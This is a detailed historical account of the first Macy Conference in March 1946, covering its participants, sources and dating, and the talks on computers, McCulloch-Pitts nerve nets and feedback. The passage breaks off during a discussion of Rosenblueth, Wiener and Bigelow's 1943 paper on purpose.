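# The First Macy Conference, March 1946: Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems

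## How the meeting came about, who attended and how the two days ran

The first Macy Conference was a two-day meeting in New York in March 1946 on "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems". About twenty mathematicians, physiologists, psychiatrists, psychologists and social scientists took part. The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, sponsored it, and the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch chaired it. Nine more meetings had followed by 1953, and they gave rise to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named only after the first meeting.

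Feedback occurs when part of a system's output, or information about it, returns to the input and affects what the system does next. A thermostat, for example, senses the warmth a furnace produces and turns the furnace off when the room reaches the chosen temperature and on again when the room cools. This is negative feedback (McCulloch preferred "inverse") because it shrinks the gap between the present state and the target. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl.

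The furnace and the room also form a circular causal system. The furnace changes the temperature, and the temperature changes what the furnace does next, so it makes little sense to ask which is the cause. Teleology is explanation by purpose. Scientists had long distrusted it because it seems to let a future state, the warm room, cause a present event. A thermostat has a goal in a perfectly good sense, but it responds to the present difference between the actual temperature and the chosen one. The group called such devices teleological mechanisms, and the ambitious idea behind the meeting was that bodies, brains and perhaps societies are full of them.

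### Two groups

The Foundation had first heard this idea in May 1942, at a small invited meeting on "Cerebral Inhibition". The American Society for Cybernetics, in *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, gives the official topics as hypnotism, with Milton Erickson as speaker, and the conditioned reflex, with Howard Liddell. But what excited people was a report by the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth on goal-directed behaviour in machines and organisms. He had been working out these ideas with Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, and the three published them the next year. McCulloch attended, as did the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie and the social scientist Lawrence Frank. Bateson and McCulloch each saw at once what the ideas might do for their own subjects, but the war then dispersed the group.

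The American Society for Cybernetics argues that the basic agenda of cybernetics was already recognisable in 1942, and that the later conferences amplified it more than they created it. That is fair for feedback but less so for computing machines, which a second group introduced.

The historian Sugimoto (杉本) used letters to reconstruct this group's history in *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*, a study of how Wiener's plans changed between 1942 and 1945. In October 1944 Wiener proposed a discussion of computing machines, communication engineering, prediction and control. In December he sent out invitations with the mathematician John von Neumann and Howard Aiken, who was building an automatic calculator at Harvard. In one of their letters, they suggested calling the group the "Teleological Society". Its members would study how people and animals realise purposes, and how mechanical and electrical devices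 might imitate them.

They met at Princeton on 6 and 7 January 1945. Von Neumann was joined by people who worked on computing and statistics, including S. S. Wilks and Herman Goldstine, who was working with him on high-speed machines. McCulloch, the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó and the young logician Walter Pitts also attended. A few days later von Neumann circulated four lines of research: filtering and prediction, fast computation for statistics, fast computation for differential equations, and neurology. Wiener thought the meeting a great success, but he objected that nobody had taken up the step from machines that calculate to machines that control, where his own work with Rosenblueth and Bigelow belonged. He told Rosenblueth that he would not be satisfied until the two of them were part of the scheme. The society never met again, which Sugimoto attributes to von Neumann's refusal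 of a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Wiener taught.

McCulloch gives a livelier account of the Princeton meeting in *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*. The organisers asked him and Lorente de Nó to imagine two sealed boxes captured from the Germans, with inputs and outputs labelled and nothing else known. The first had exploded when someone opened it, and the question was what to do with the second. Wiener, who had been snoring, woke up and recommended feeding it random noise and recording the output, and he and von Neumann then argued about this until lunch. The story shows engineers and physiologists treating a machine and a brain as the same kind of puzzle. But McCulloch dates it to the winter of 1943–44, a year too early according to the letters, so some caution is warranted where his memory is the only evidence.

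### The Foundation's plan

Josiah Macy's daughter, Kate Macy Ladd, had endowed the Foundation in 1930 for the advancement of medicine. It is unrelated to the department store. Lawrence Frank, a former senior executive there, had been interested since about 1929 in the physiologist Walter Cannon's work on homeostasis, the way the body keeps its temperature or blood chemistry steady, and wondered what it might mean for child development. At around the same time, his protégé Frank Fremont-Smith, who now headed the Foundation's medical office, had helped to set up an informal discussion network on homeostasis and neurophysiology. Both men were therefore already interested in regulation when Rosenblueth offered them a general account of it, which helps explain why a medical foundation took an interest in thermostats and gun turrets.

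Several people pressed for a sequel. McCulloch recalled that he and Rosenblueth had lobbied Fremont-Smith from 1942 onwards, and the American Society for Cybernetics adds that Bateson approached him as soon as the war ended. Fremont-Smith had in mind a meeting of biologists, neurophysiologists and mathematicians, close to the interests of McCulloch and Pitts, but at Bateson's urging he also invited social and behavioural scientists. *Cybernetics* (Pias, 2004) cites a letter to McCulloch of 8 February 1946 describing three bodies of material that needed a common theory: the principles of the new computers, recent neurophysiology, and a less clearly defined area covering psychiatry, anthropology and sociology.

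Fremont-Smith convened the group, represented the Foundation and occasionally mediated. McCulloch chose the members, with advice, and ran the sessions. Frank held no office in 1946, but he and his old friend Mead gave the social scientists some influence at the meeting.

Fremont-Smith's format was two full days of mostly conversation among invited people, though papers were allowed. According to McCulloch, he and Fremont-Smith agreed to limit attendance to twenty-five, including guests, and to have at least two people from every field so that someone in the room would understand each speaker's jargon. McCulloch agreed to chair on the condition that Fremont-Smith sit beside him and kick his "stupid shins" when necessary. No series was promised. Fremont-Smith told the participants at the opening, "Each group, when it comes together, is an experiment", and said the Foundation would arrange another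 meeting if they wanted one.

### The participants

The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the conferences lists twenty-one members of the core group, the regular attendees of the series, as present at the first meeting.

| Field | Members present in March 1946 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Norbert Wiener, John von Neumann, Walter Pitts, Leonard J. Savage |
| Electrical engineering | Julian Bigelow |
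| Physiology and neurophysiology | Arturo Rosenblueth, Rafael Lorente de Nó, Ralph W. Gerard |
| Neuroanatomy | Gerhardt von Bonin |
| Psychiatry and neuropsychiatry | Warren McCulloch (chairman), Lawrence Kubie |
| Psychology | Heinrich Klüver, Kurt Lewin, Molly Harrower |
| Anthropology | Gregory Bateson, Margaret Mead |
| Sociology | Paul Lazarsfeld |
| Social science and child development | Lawrence Frank |
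| Ecology | G. Evelyn Hutchinson |
| Philosophy | F. S. C. Northrop |
| Medicine, for the Foundation | Frank Fremont-Smith |

There was one guest, whom the society names only as Bremer.

The guest list broke McCulloch's rule of two, with only one engineer (Bigelow), one sociologist (Lazarsfeld), one ecologist (Hutchinson) and one philosopher (Northrop). The two earlier meetings were also unevenly represented. Everyone named above as hearing Rosenblueth in 1942 came back. Wiener, von Neumann, Lorente de Nó, Pitts and McCulloch came from the Princeton meeting, but Goldstine, Wilks and the other specialists in computing and statistics did not attend, which left von Neumann almost alone in representing computing machines. McCulloch is the only person whom every account places at both earlier meetings. Rosenblueth and Bigelow both came, as Wiener had wanted.

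### The programme

The first day is well documented. Fremont-Smith's papers at Harvard contain a "Macy Conference Manuscript, 1946", and Sugimoto cites the talks from it page by page. In the morning von Neumann described electronic computers, often comparing them to the nervous system, and Lorente de Nó followed on the electrical behaviour of nerve cells. In the afternoon Wiener spoke about automata, feedback and communication. Rosenblueth then closed the session by applying Wiener's notion of feedback to cases from neurology.

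Pias, working from the agenda, points out that the planners paired the talks, hoping each speaker would provide examples for the other. Von Neumann's topic was a machine, and Lorente de Nó's was its biological counterpart. Wiener's was goal-seeking machines, and Rosenblueth's was goal-seeking bodies. In the third pair, Bateson covered the social sciences' need for theory and Northrop drew comparisons to physics. The last item was a collection of problems in psychology and psychiatry, which the planners set beside the mathematical theory of games.

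The American Society for Cybernetics describes the remaining talks without saying which day each was given. It puts McCulloch's talk on nerve nets and logic straight after Rosenblueth's, followed by Bateson's. It then mentions Klüver on how we perceive objects as constant, Harrower on perception in people with brain damage, Kubie on the repetitive behaviour of neurotics, and Northrop on whether science can ground an ethics. Rosenblueth closed the first afternoon, so these talks took place either that evening or on the second day. Evening talks were possible, since McCulloch remembered the group working through cocktails and supper, but the second day is much more likely for most of them. The talks by Klüver, Harrower and Kubie fit the last item on the agenda so well that it is reasonable to place them there. Northrop's is harder to place because the society mentions it near the end, while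 the agenda listed him beside Bateson, and speakers may not have kept to the agenda.

Before they left, the members agreed to meet again in October.

### The surviving record

The Foundation published no transactions for this meeting or the four after it. McCulloch said they tried some sessions with recording and some without, and that "nothing was printable". The American Society for Cybernetics reports that the early recordings and transcriptions yielded only fragments, and that Mead's notes are in a private shorthand that nobody can decipher.

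More of the first meeting survives than this suggests. The Harvard manuscript runs to at least sixty-seven pages, and Wiener's talk takes up about fifteen of them. It presumably comes from one of those unsatisfactory attempts at transcription, since Pias mentions that stenographers took down the first conferences. It has gaps, including the discussion that interrupted Wiener, but it is much better evidence for the opening day than anyone's memory.

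The main source for the second day is a summary of the first three conferences that McCulloch, the chairman, wrote and circulated after the third, in March 1947, a year after the event. Pias reprints it. McCulloch's better-known retrospect, *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, follows a "logical rather than chronological order", so an idea in it may come from any year of the series.

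McCulloch's papers also include a 27-page file from 1946, catalogued as *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1*. The archive's index to the file lists subject headings and does not show who attended, though people have been tempted to add names from it to the guest list. It includes all twenty-one members, along with the logician Kurt Gödel, the statistician Abraham Wald and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It also includes the psychologist Donald Marquis, who did not join the group until that October, and the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, whose first Macy appearance was at a side meeting in September. It omits Bremer, the only guest the society records.

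Most later descriptions of the meeting are based on two books, Steve Heims's *The Cybernetics Group* (1991) and Jean-Pierre Dupuy's *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000). Heims did the archival work decades after the meeting, while Dupuy was more interested in the ideas. The American Society for Cybernetics compiled its summary largely from these two books, so its agreement with them does not independently confirm their accounts.

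Participants' recollections are the most vivid source but the least reliable. Wiener wrote that the first meeting consisted largely of didactic papers by people who had been at Princeton. McCulloch denied this, saying that there were no papers and that the others challenged everyone who tried to speak. The manuscript supports Wiener's account of at least the first day, when three of the four speakers had been at Princeton and all four gave something very like a lecture. McCulloch was probably conflating several meetings. In *The Colloquy of Living Things* (1963), he wrote that member after member left the early conferences in tears and that one never returned; in the *Recollections*, several of them never returned. Accounts of how Mead broke a tooth also conflict. In one version she broke it without noticing while listening to Rosenblueth in 1942, but in McCulloch's she broke it during later,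 heated arguments.

### The date

The American Society for Cybernetics dates the meeting to 8–9 March 1946. Sugimoto gives the same two days but in 1945, two months after the Princeton meeting. This must be a slip, because the manuscript cited for the meeting is dated 1946 and the planning letters are from February 1946. The online encyclopaedia article *Macy conferences*, in a copy from March 2026, gives 21–22 March 1946 instead.

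The days of the week slightly favour the alternative date of 21–22 March 1946, a Thursday and Friday, because the conferences of 23–24 October 1947 and 24–25 March 1949 fell on the same days. A meeting on 8–9 March would have run from Friday into Saturday. This is weak evidence, because the Princeton meeting had occupied a whole weekend. The earlier date has better support, from a society drawing on Heims's research and from a historian who used the Harvard papers, so 8–9 March is preferable unless a dated invitation or programme is found that contradicts it.

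## The talks on computing machines and nerve nets

Von Neumann opened the first morning with a talk on electronic computers, which few of his listeners can have known much about. The US Army had shown ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, to the press only the month before. The American Society for Cybernetics describes his talk only as a detailed overview of the state of the art, so the best guide to what he could have told the group is his *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), a plan for ENIAC's successor. Nobody had built the EDVAC yet, so much of what he had to describe existed only on paper.

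### Computers

Von Neumann divided the computer into five parts: arithmetic, control, memory, input and output. He compared the first three to the neurons that link other neurons, and the input and output to sensory and motor neurons.

Each of the machine's basic elements has at least two stable states. A stimulus switches an element from one state to another, and the element then sends out stimuli that can switch several others. The element's own power supply provides the energy for these stimuli, so a signal does not fade as it passes down a chain of elements. A vacuum tube comes close to having just two states, because it either passes current or does not. Von Neumann concluded that the machine should do its arithmetic in binary, with only the digits 0 and 1.

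Tubes were also fast. They could react in about a millionth of a second, compared with a thousandth for a neuron and a hundredth for a telegraph relay. To multiply two numbers of 27 binary digits (about eight decimal digits), a machine has to pair every digit of one with every digit of the other, which takes 27 × 27 = 729 steps. Combining the results brings the total to between 1,000 and 1,500. Relays working one step at a time would need at least ten seconds or so, no better than a desk calculator, while tubes would need about a thousandth of a second. A tube machine was therefore fast enough to work one step at a time, which kept the number of parts down.

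Such a machine needs a large memory for its intermediate results, tables and instructions. Existing computers took their instructions from punched cards, paper tape or plugboards, but von Neumann thought a very fast machine would be of limited use unless it held them internally. He wanted a single memory in which any part could hold either instructions or numbers. The control unit carries out the instructions stored there, so the machine can be set up for a new problem by changing the instructions, without rewiring.

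The historian William Aspray, introducing a reprint of the report, notes that the ENIAC team at the University of Pennsylvania had begun to consider storing instructions at least eight months before von Neumann joined them. Goldstine then circulated the draft without von Neumann's knowledge and with only von Neumann's name on it. The team's senior engineers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, maintained that the idea of storing the program was essentially theirs. But Aspray credits von Neumann with describing the ideas in theoretical form, without the engineering details. That form was also the most useful to the Macy group, since a description that does not depend on tubes might apply to neurons.

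Von Neumann could also have told them about universal computation. In 1936 the British logician Alan Turing had described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Turing proved that one such machine can do the work of any other, even a much larger one, if its tape carries a description of the other machine. In a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann said this was no more mysterious than reading a dictionary and a grammar and following their instructions. He had already explained Turing's result in lectures in 1945, but it is uncertain whether he did so again in March 1946, because the society's summary does not mention it.

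### Nerve cells

Lorente de Nó followed with the physiology, which the society's summary covers just as briefly. The other speakers' models relied on a few facts that physiologists of the time broadly accepted. A neuron sends a full impulse or none at all, and a stronger stimulus does not produce a bigger impulse. The impulse reaches the next neuron at a junction called a synapse, after a delay of about a thousandth of a second. One impulse may not be enough to make that neuron fire, but several arriving together or in quick succession can add up until it does, an effect called summation. At some synapses, an impulse instead inhibits the next neuron.

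Lorente de Nó's discovery about nystagmus mattered a great deal to McCulloch. In nystagmus the eyes flick rhythmically from side to side, as they do for a while after a person stops spinning. McCulloch credits Lorente de Nó with showing that closed chains of neurons sustain the activity after the stimulus has ended. If neuron A excites B, B excites C and C excites A again, activity can keep circulating, and the chain is called a reverberating circuit. The psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie had earlier suggested such loops as a basis for thinking, to replace the tiny muscle movements that behaviourists had proposed but could not find.

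### McCulloch's nets

Later in the meeting, McCulloch presented the model that he and Pitts had published in 1943 in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. Von Neumann had already cited the paper in the EDVAC report and used its idealised neurons to describe the computer's circuits.

In a McCulloch-Pitts net, time advances in equal steps, and each neuron has a fixed threshold. A neuron fires at time t + 1 if the number of its excitatory inputs active at time t reaches the threshold and no inhibitory input is active. With inputs from two other neurons, it can perform different logical operations, depending on its connections and threshold.

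| Operation | Input from A | Input from B | Threshold | The neuron fires at t + 1 if, at t, |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | excitatory | excitatory | 2 | both A and B fired |
| A OR B | excitatory | excitatory | 1 | at least one of them fired |
| A but not B | excitatory | inhibitory | 1 | A fired and B did not |

If A fires at every step, a neuron that computes "A but not B" computes "not B". AND, OR and NOT are enough to construct any statement in propositional logic, the logic of whole statements and the ways of combining them. More complicated statements take more steps. For "A or B, but not both", one neuron computes "A but not B", another computes "B but not A", and a third with threshold 1 receives both results. If A alone fires at time t, the first neuron fires at t + 1 and the third at t + 2. If A and B fire together, each inhibits the neuron that the other excites, so the third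 neuron does not fire.

So far a net responds only to recent inputs. To give it a memory, connect a neuron's output back to its own input. Let C have threshold 1, with excitatory inputs from A and from itself. Then

C(t + 1) = A(t) OR C(t).

A single pulse from A at time 0 makes C fire at time 1. C's firing then makes it fire at time 2, and so on indefinitely, although A never fires again. An inhibitory input from another neuron can stop C and clear the memory. C's continued firing shows that A fired in the past, but not when.

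According to the American Society for Cybernetics, McCulloch suggested in March 1946 that memory might depend on impulses circulating in this way. The idea was attractive because a net could store a memory without any change in its connections, and because Lorente de Nó had found real loops in the nervous system. The engineers were planning a similar kind of storage for the EDVAC, using acoustic tanks in which pulses travelled through mercury as sound and the machine sent them round again when they reached the end. McCulloch later cited the acoustic tank as an example of reverberating memory.

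A loop of neurons could store a memory, but that is not evidence that the brain stores its memories this way. McCulloch himself wrote that loops were "logically sufficient, but physiologically improbable" as an explanation of all memory. He thought reverberation in these loops was the only storage left to patients with presbyophrenia, a form of senile dementia, which implies that healthy people have another kind too.

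Malapi-Nelson (2015) reports in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* that Lorente de Nó's Macy talk suggested how to apply the McCulloch-Pitts model to the brain. Even if it did, he too had serious reservations about the model by 1948, when he told von Neumann that he could remember what von Neumann had just said but the McCulloch-Pitts automaton could not. He said it might be possible to give the automaton a memory, but it would then lack the properties of the human nervous system. Von Neumann largely agreed, replying that one could build a memory from switching elements, but that this was inefficient and nature did not seem to do it.

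In his talk, McCulloch also distinguished the mechanics of a message from its meaning. A pulse in one of his nets is a physical event that also stands for the truth of some statement. In 1948 he described a signal as "no more than a proposition on the move".

Their model deliberately simplifies the neuron. Real neurons are not synchronized, their thresholds change after they fire, and an inhibitory impulse may weaken a response without preventing it. McCulloch and Pitts also gave no rule by which a net could learn, which is a more serious omission in a theory of mind. The designer chooses the connections and thresholds, and experience does not improve them. The model therefore offered little help with Bateson's question at the same meeting, whether computers could learn to learn. The *Introduction to Volume I* of McCulloch's collected works calls the theory "certainly wrong" and compares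 it to Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which was also wrong but led to a better theory.

### Whether the brain is digital

The physiologist Ralph Gerard objected that the brain is much more analogue than digital. A digital device represents numbers by separate stable states, such as the positions of beads on an abacus. An analogue device represents them by a continuous quantity, such as a voltage or a length on a slide rule. If Gerard was right, a net of on-off neurons was the wrong kind of model for the brain.

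The society does not report a reply from the meeting, but von Neumann answered the objection at length in 1948. He conceded that the body as a whole is a mixture of digital and analogue processes. For example, the nerve that monitors blood pressure sends separate impulses, but the muscles they control change the pressure continuously, and the new pressure acts on the nerve again. He also accepted that a neuron is an analogue device if examined closely enough, because a stimulus too weak to make it fire still produces a graded response. But the same is true of a vacuum tube. He argued that a component should be classified by how it behaves in normal use, and that both normally behave as switches.

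That answers the point about single neurons well, but it is a weaker answer to Gerard, who was talking about the brain's operations. Gerard could have supported his view with one of von Neumann's own examples. A nerve that signals pressure may fire 125 times a second under high pressure and 71 times a second under low pressure. Von Neumann called this a digital organ that counts. But if the information is in the firing rate, and the rate rises smoothly with the pressure, the nerve is using one continuous quantity to represent another.

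Von Neumann's better argument was about precision. In an analogue machine, an accuracy of one part in a thousand was easy, one in 100,000 very difficult and one in a million impossible with the technology of the day. A digital machine needed only one more digit for each tenfold increase in accuracy. The psychologist Karl Lashley replied that organisms are not precise anyway. Someone looking at a bookshelf can immediately make a rough guess at how many books it holds, but needs much longer to count them.

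Von Neumann pointed out that even a rough answer may require very precise steps. In a calculation with 100 million multiplications, random rounding errors grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the total error is about 10,000 times the error in one step. For the final answer to be accurate to within 10 per cent, each step must be accurate to about one part in 100,000. He suspected that the brain faces a similar problem and solves it by some technique distantly related to digital computing, but admitted that nobody knew what that technique was.

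### How a brain recognises form

The psychologist Heinrich Klüver said that psychology had no good account of how a brain recognises form. A plate, for example, looks round from almost any angle, although its image on the retina is usually an ellipse. Klüver suggested that feedback helps to keep perceived objects constant in this way.

Recognizing the same shape in different views was an awkward problem for McCulloch and Pitts. A net that detects a square at one place on the retina is easy to design, but a square slightly to the left stimulates different cells. Adding a separate net for every position, size and angle would not explain what all the squares have in common.

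They published their answer in 1947, in *How We Know Universals*. The idea was to compute an invariant, a quantity that stays the same when the image moves or changes size. One method is to apply every permitted transformation to the image, run the same test on each version and average the results. For example, the image could be a pattern of two active receptors in a ring of five light receptors, and the test could be whether receptors 1 and 2 are both active. The pattern is rotated through all five positions. If the two active receptors are neighbours, the test succeeds in exactly one position, so the average is 1/5. If there is a gap between them, it never succeeds and the average is 0. The average does not depend on where the pair starts, because a different start only changes the order of the five positions.

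The other method uses negative feedback to put the image into a standard position, as when the eyes turn to bring an object to the centre of view. A single net can then examine the image. This is close to what Klüver had suggested about constancy.

Both methods require a list of the permitted transformations. That is reasonable for position and size, but von Neumann showed in 1948 how quickly it becomes impractical. People recognise triangles that have curved sides, have parts of their sides missing, or are indicated only by shading. The list keeps growing, and it is unclear where it should stop. Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of seeing resemblances. He suggested that the simplest description of visual resemblance might be the wiring diagram of the visual brain, in which case logic could not provide a short explanation of what the wiring does.

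Molly Harrower spoke about differences in perception between normal people and people with brain damage. The American Society for Cybernetics records her subject but not her findings, so it is unclear how far her evidence counted against McCulloch. Brain damage was a difficulty for his model because an AND neuron that loses one of its two inputs never fires again, whereas people often go on perceiving, more or less well, after losing many neurons.

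The biologist Paul Weiss put a version of this objection to von Neumann in 1948. He said that the nervous system copes with injuries nobody could have foreseen, while a machine's designer can only provide for expected ones. Von Neumann disagreed, because a designer need only foresee the general type of error. A machine that makes one mistake in 10¹⁰ operations will make about 100 mistakes in a calculation of 10¹² operations, and so be useless. But three such machines can run together, comparing their results after every operation and continuing with the majority's answer. This system fails only if two machines go wrong on the same operation. The probability of this is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for any one operation, since there are three possible pairs, and about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 33 million, for the whole calculation.

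The calculation assumes that the machines fail independently. A stroke or a bullet wound destroys neighbouring cells together, so a brain using this method would need its copies to be far apart. But the calculation shows that unreliable parts can make a reliable whole, which a single McCulloch-Pitts net does not show.

### Von Neumann's change of mind

On 29 November 1946, eight months after the first conference, von Neumann wrote to Wiener that they had probably chosen the wrong thing to study. He thought the human brain was perhaps the most difficult subject they could have picked, and that the work of Turing, McCulloch and Pitts had left the situation "rather worse than better than before". Malapi-Nelson quotes the letter at length.

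He complained that their results were too general. If any behaviour that one can describe exactly can be produced by some net, then observing the behaviour does not reveal which net the brain uses. One has to go back to the microscope to find out. The available methods were also hopelessly crude, and he compared neurology to studying ENIAC with a fire hose. Simpler animals would not help much. An ant has fewer neurons, but its chemistry is harder to get at, its malfunctions are less familiar and it cannot describe what it perceives.

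He even doubted whether the neuron was the right unit. Some single cells live and reproduce on their own, so he was suspicious of treating a cell as a simple component. He proposed starting with viruses and understanding them in the detail of an engineering drawing that shows every nut and bolt. People manage to understand locomotives, which might have tens of thousands of parts.

Von Neumann told Wiener in a letter that these problems had troubled him for much of the year. Malapi-Nelson infers that von Neumann already had doubts when he spoke in March. This is plausible, but the letter is the only evidence for it. Wiener seems never to have mentioned the letter to anyone.

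Malapi-Nelson's description of the 1948 lecture as a "gloves-off attack" on the McCulloch-Pitts model is too strong. Von Neumann called their theorems "remarkable" and thought they had settled an old argument, because nobody could now claim that some exactly described mental function was beyond any possible mechanism. But they had not shown that the mechanism would fit inside a skull. The largest computers had about 20,000 switching elements and the brain about 10 billion neurons, and a net drawn up from a complete description of human behaviour might be too large for the physical universe. McCulloch joked about the engineering at the same symposium. He calculated that, since tubes are about a thousand times faster than neurons, ten million of them could match a brain, but it would take Niagara Falls to power them.

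Von Neumann ended the lecture with the simpler problem he had wanted to work on since the letter, how a machine could reproduce. His solution was to separate the description of a machine from the means of building it. A builder must contain both, so it could seemingly build only something less complicated than itself. He imagined a machine A that can build anything from a description, a machine B that can copy a description, and a controller C that operates them in turn. Together they form D, which is given a description of D. A follows the description and builds a second D, B copies the description, and C puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. The result is another D with its own description, exactly like the original. The description covers only D and not itself, so there is no infinite regress. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and pointed out that an accidental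 change to it would behave like a mutation, usually fatal but occasionally passed on.

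## The talks on feedback and purpose

Wiener opened the first afternoon with a survey of self-regulating machines. According to Sugimoto, he never defined an automaton precisely, saying only that it involved feedback and controlled itself, and he traced its history back to eighteenth-century clockwork. A clockwork figure goes through the same motions whatever is happening around it. Newer automata, such as the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns, had what Wiener called "sense organs", which a "communication channel" connected to the centre. He also distinguished feedback that keeps a machine steady from feedback that carries it towards a goal. The second kind interested him more because he saw it in the behaviour of both machines and living things.

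The standard example of steadying feedback is the steam governor. It does not appear in Sugimoto's account of the talk, but the group often used it later. McCulloch and Pitts, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, call James Watt's governor of 1784 the first teleological machine. Two balls hang on rods from a rotating shaft. When the engine speeds up, they swing outwards and rise, which closes the steam valves. When it slows down, they fall and the valves open. James Clerk Maxwell published the mathematical theory in 1868. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) calls his paper the first significant one on feedback mechanisms. Even so, engineers in one trade after another had to rediscover feedback for themselves, and it was not used in telephone amplifiers until about 1934.

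Engineers were therefore already familiar with feedback by 1946. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering says the novelty was how far Wiener and his colleagues generalised it, to animals and to intentional human action.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener came to the subject through war work. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, and Malapi-Nelson notes that the target might have moved two miles by then. From 1941 Wiener and Bigelow worked on a predictor, a machine that would calculate an aircraft's future position from its tracked path. Existing methods worked reasonably well against bombers that flew straight, but not against fighters that twisted and turned.

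A fighter pilot can't manoeuvre freely, because too sharp a turn will make him black out or break up the plane. Moving the controls changes the plane's acceleration, which takes time to change its velocity and then its position. Wiener also thought that a pilot under fire would probably fall back on the manoeuvres he had practised. The plane's recent path was therefore some guide to where it would be in the next few seconds. Wiener and Bigelow used the statistics of such paths to work out which prediction would have the smallest average squared error. They also found that the better an apparatus was at predicting smooth curves, the more easily a small irregularity made it oscillate.

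The predictor was never used in combat. Wiener admitted that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for predicting curved paths, although the government used the same mathematics to smooth data. But in designing the predictor, he and Bigelow had to treat people as parts of the system, because a human gunner usually tracked the target and a human pilot flew it. They concluded that feedback is extremely important in voluntary movement. A person decides to pick up a pencil without deciding which muscles to contract, and the movement proceeds by reducing the distance still to go.

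### How correction becomes oscillation

A feedback device compares its output with its input and acts on the difference. Let the forward gain G be the number by which it multiplies this difference, and let the return gain H be the number by which it multiplies the output on the way back. For a steady input x and output y,

y = G(x − Hy), and therefore y/x = G/(1 + GH).

If G = 9 and H = 1, the ratio is 9/10. If a ship's wheel is set for a rudder angle of 10 degrees, the rudder settles at 9 degrees, because the remaining difference of 1 degree, multiplied by 9, is just enough to hold it there. If a heavier load reduces G by 10 per cent, to 8.1, the ratio falls only to 8.1/9.1, or about 0.89, a drop of about 1 per cent. For Wiener, the great advantage of feedback was that it makes performance depend less on the load.

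Raising G to 99 would bring the rudder to 9.9 degrees, but high gain can make the system unstable because signals take time to travel. If feedback always arrives one step late in the device with G = 9, the commanded angle is first 90 degrees, then 9 × (10 − 90) = −720 degrees, and a real rudder would swing hard from one side to the other. Wiener showed that when the only lag is a fixed delay, the system is stable only if GH is less than 1. McCulloch and Pitts state the rule in terms of a disturbance that travels round the loop. If it returns at its original size, the system keeps oscillating. If it returns larger, the oscillations grow until the system breaks or something limits them. Devices that respond gradually can often remain stable with GH far above 1.

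A simple numerical example, added as an illustration and not taken from the meeting, shows the effect of the delay. Let x(t) be the error at step t, and suppose that the device corrects it by subtracting k times the error from one step earlier:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k·x(t − 1).

The error is 1 at the first two steps.

| Step | k = 0.25 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
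| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −1 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.31 | −1 | −1.16 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.91 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0 | −1.01 |
| 9 | 0.02 | −1 | −2.55 |

The error dies away when k = 0.25, repeats every six steps forever when k = 1, and swings more and more widely when k = 1.2. When k = 1, the device is on target at step 2, but it is still correcting the error it had at step 1, so it overshoots. Engineers call this oscillation hunting. Without the delay, k = 1 would have removed the whole error in one step, and k = 1.2 would have overshot slightly and then settled.

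### Tremor

Wiener and Bigelow's tracking apparatus oscillated violently when they made it too sensitive. They asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes patients overshoot and oscillate uncontrollably when they try to pick up a pencil. He immediately said yes. The condition, called purpose tremor, often follows damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described the usual test for cerebellar damage. The patient shows no obvious movement problem at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. They compared this to a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots further at every turn, and suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

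In March 1946 Rosenblueth spoke after Wiener and applied his definition of feedback to nystagmus and several diseases. Sugimoto does not list the diseases, but purpose tremor was very probably one of them, since it had started the collaboration. Wiener's book also describes tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis in which feedback is missing because damage to the spinal nerves more or less destroys the sense of where the limbs are. The patient cannot pick up a pencil without watching his hand or finding some other substitute for the lost sense.

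The resemblance between a trembling hand and a hunting machine was a good reason to investigate the cerebellum, but weak evidence about what it does, because oscillations that look alike can have different causes. Parkinson's disease also produces a tremor, but typically at rest, and it often eases when the patient attempts a task. Wiener mentions surgeons with the disease who operate quite efficiently. He attributed this tremor to a fault in a different set of feedbacks that maintain posture. He may have been right, but one could explain almost any tremor by assigning it its own feedback loop. To test the explanation, one would have to measure a particular loop and predict how fast it would oscillate.

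### Purpose without a future cause

The 1943 paper, which contains no mathematics and reports no experiments, classifies behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs and ignores its internal structure. It defines behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that can be detected from outside. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it and passive otherwise, as with a thrown stone.

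Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo therefore has a purpose, but a clock does not, although its designer had one, because its movement is not directed to a final condition.

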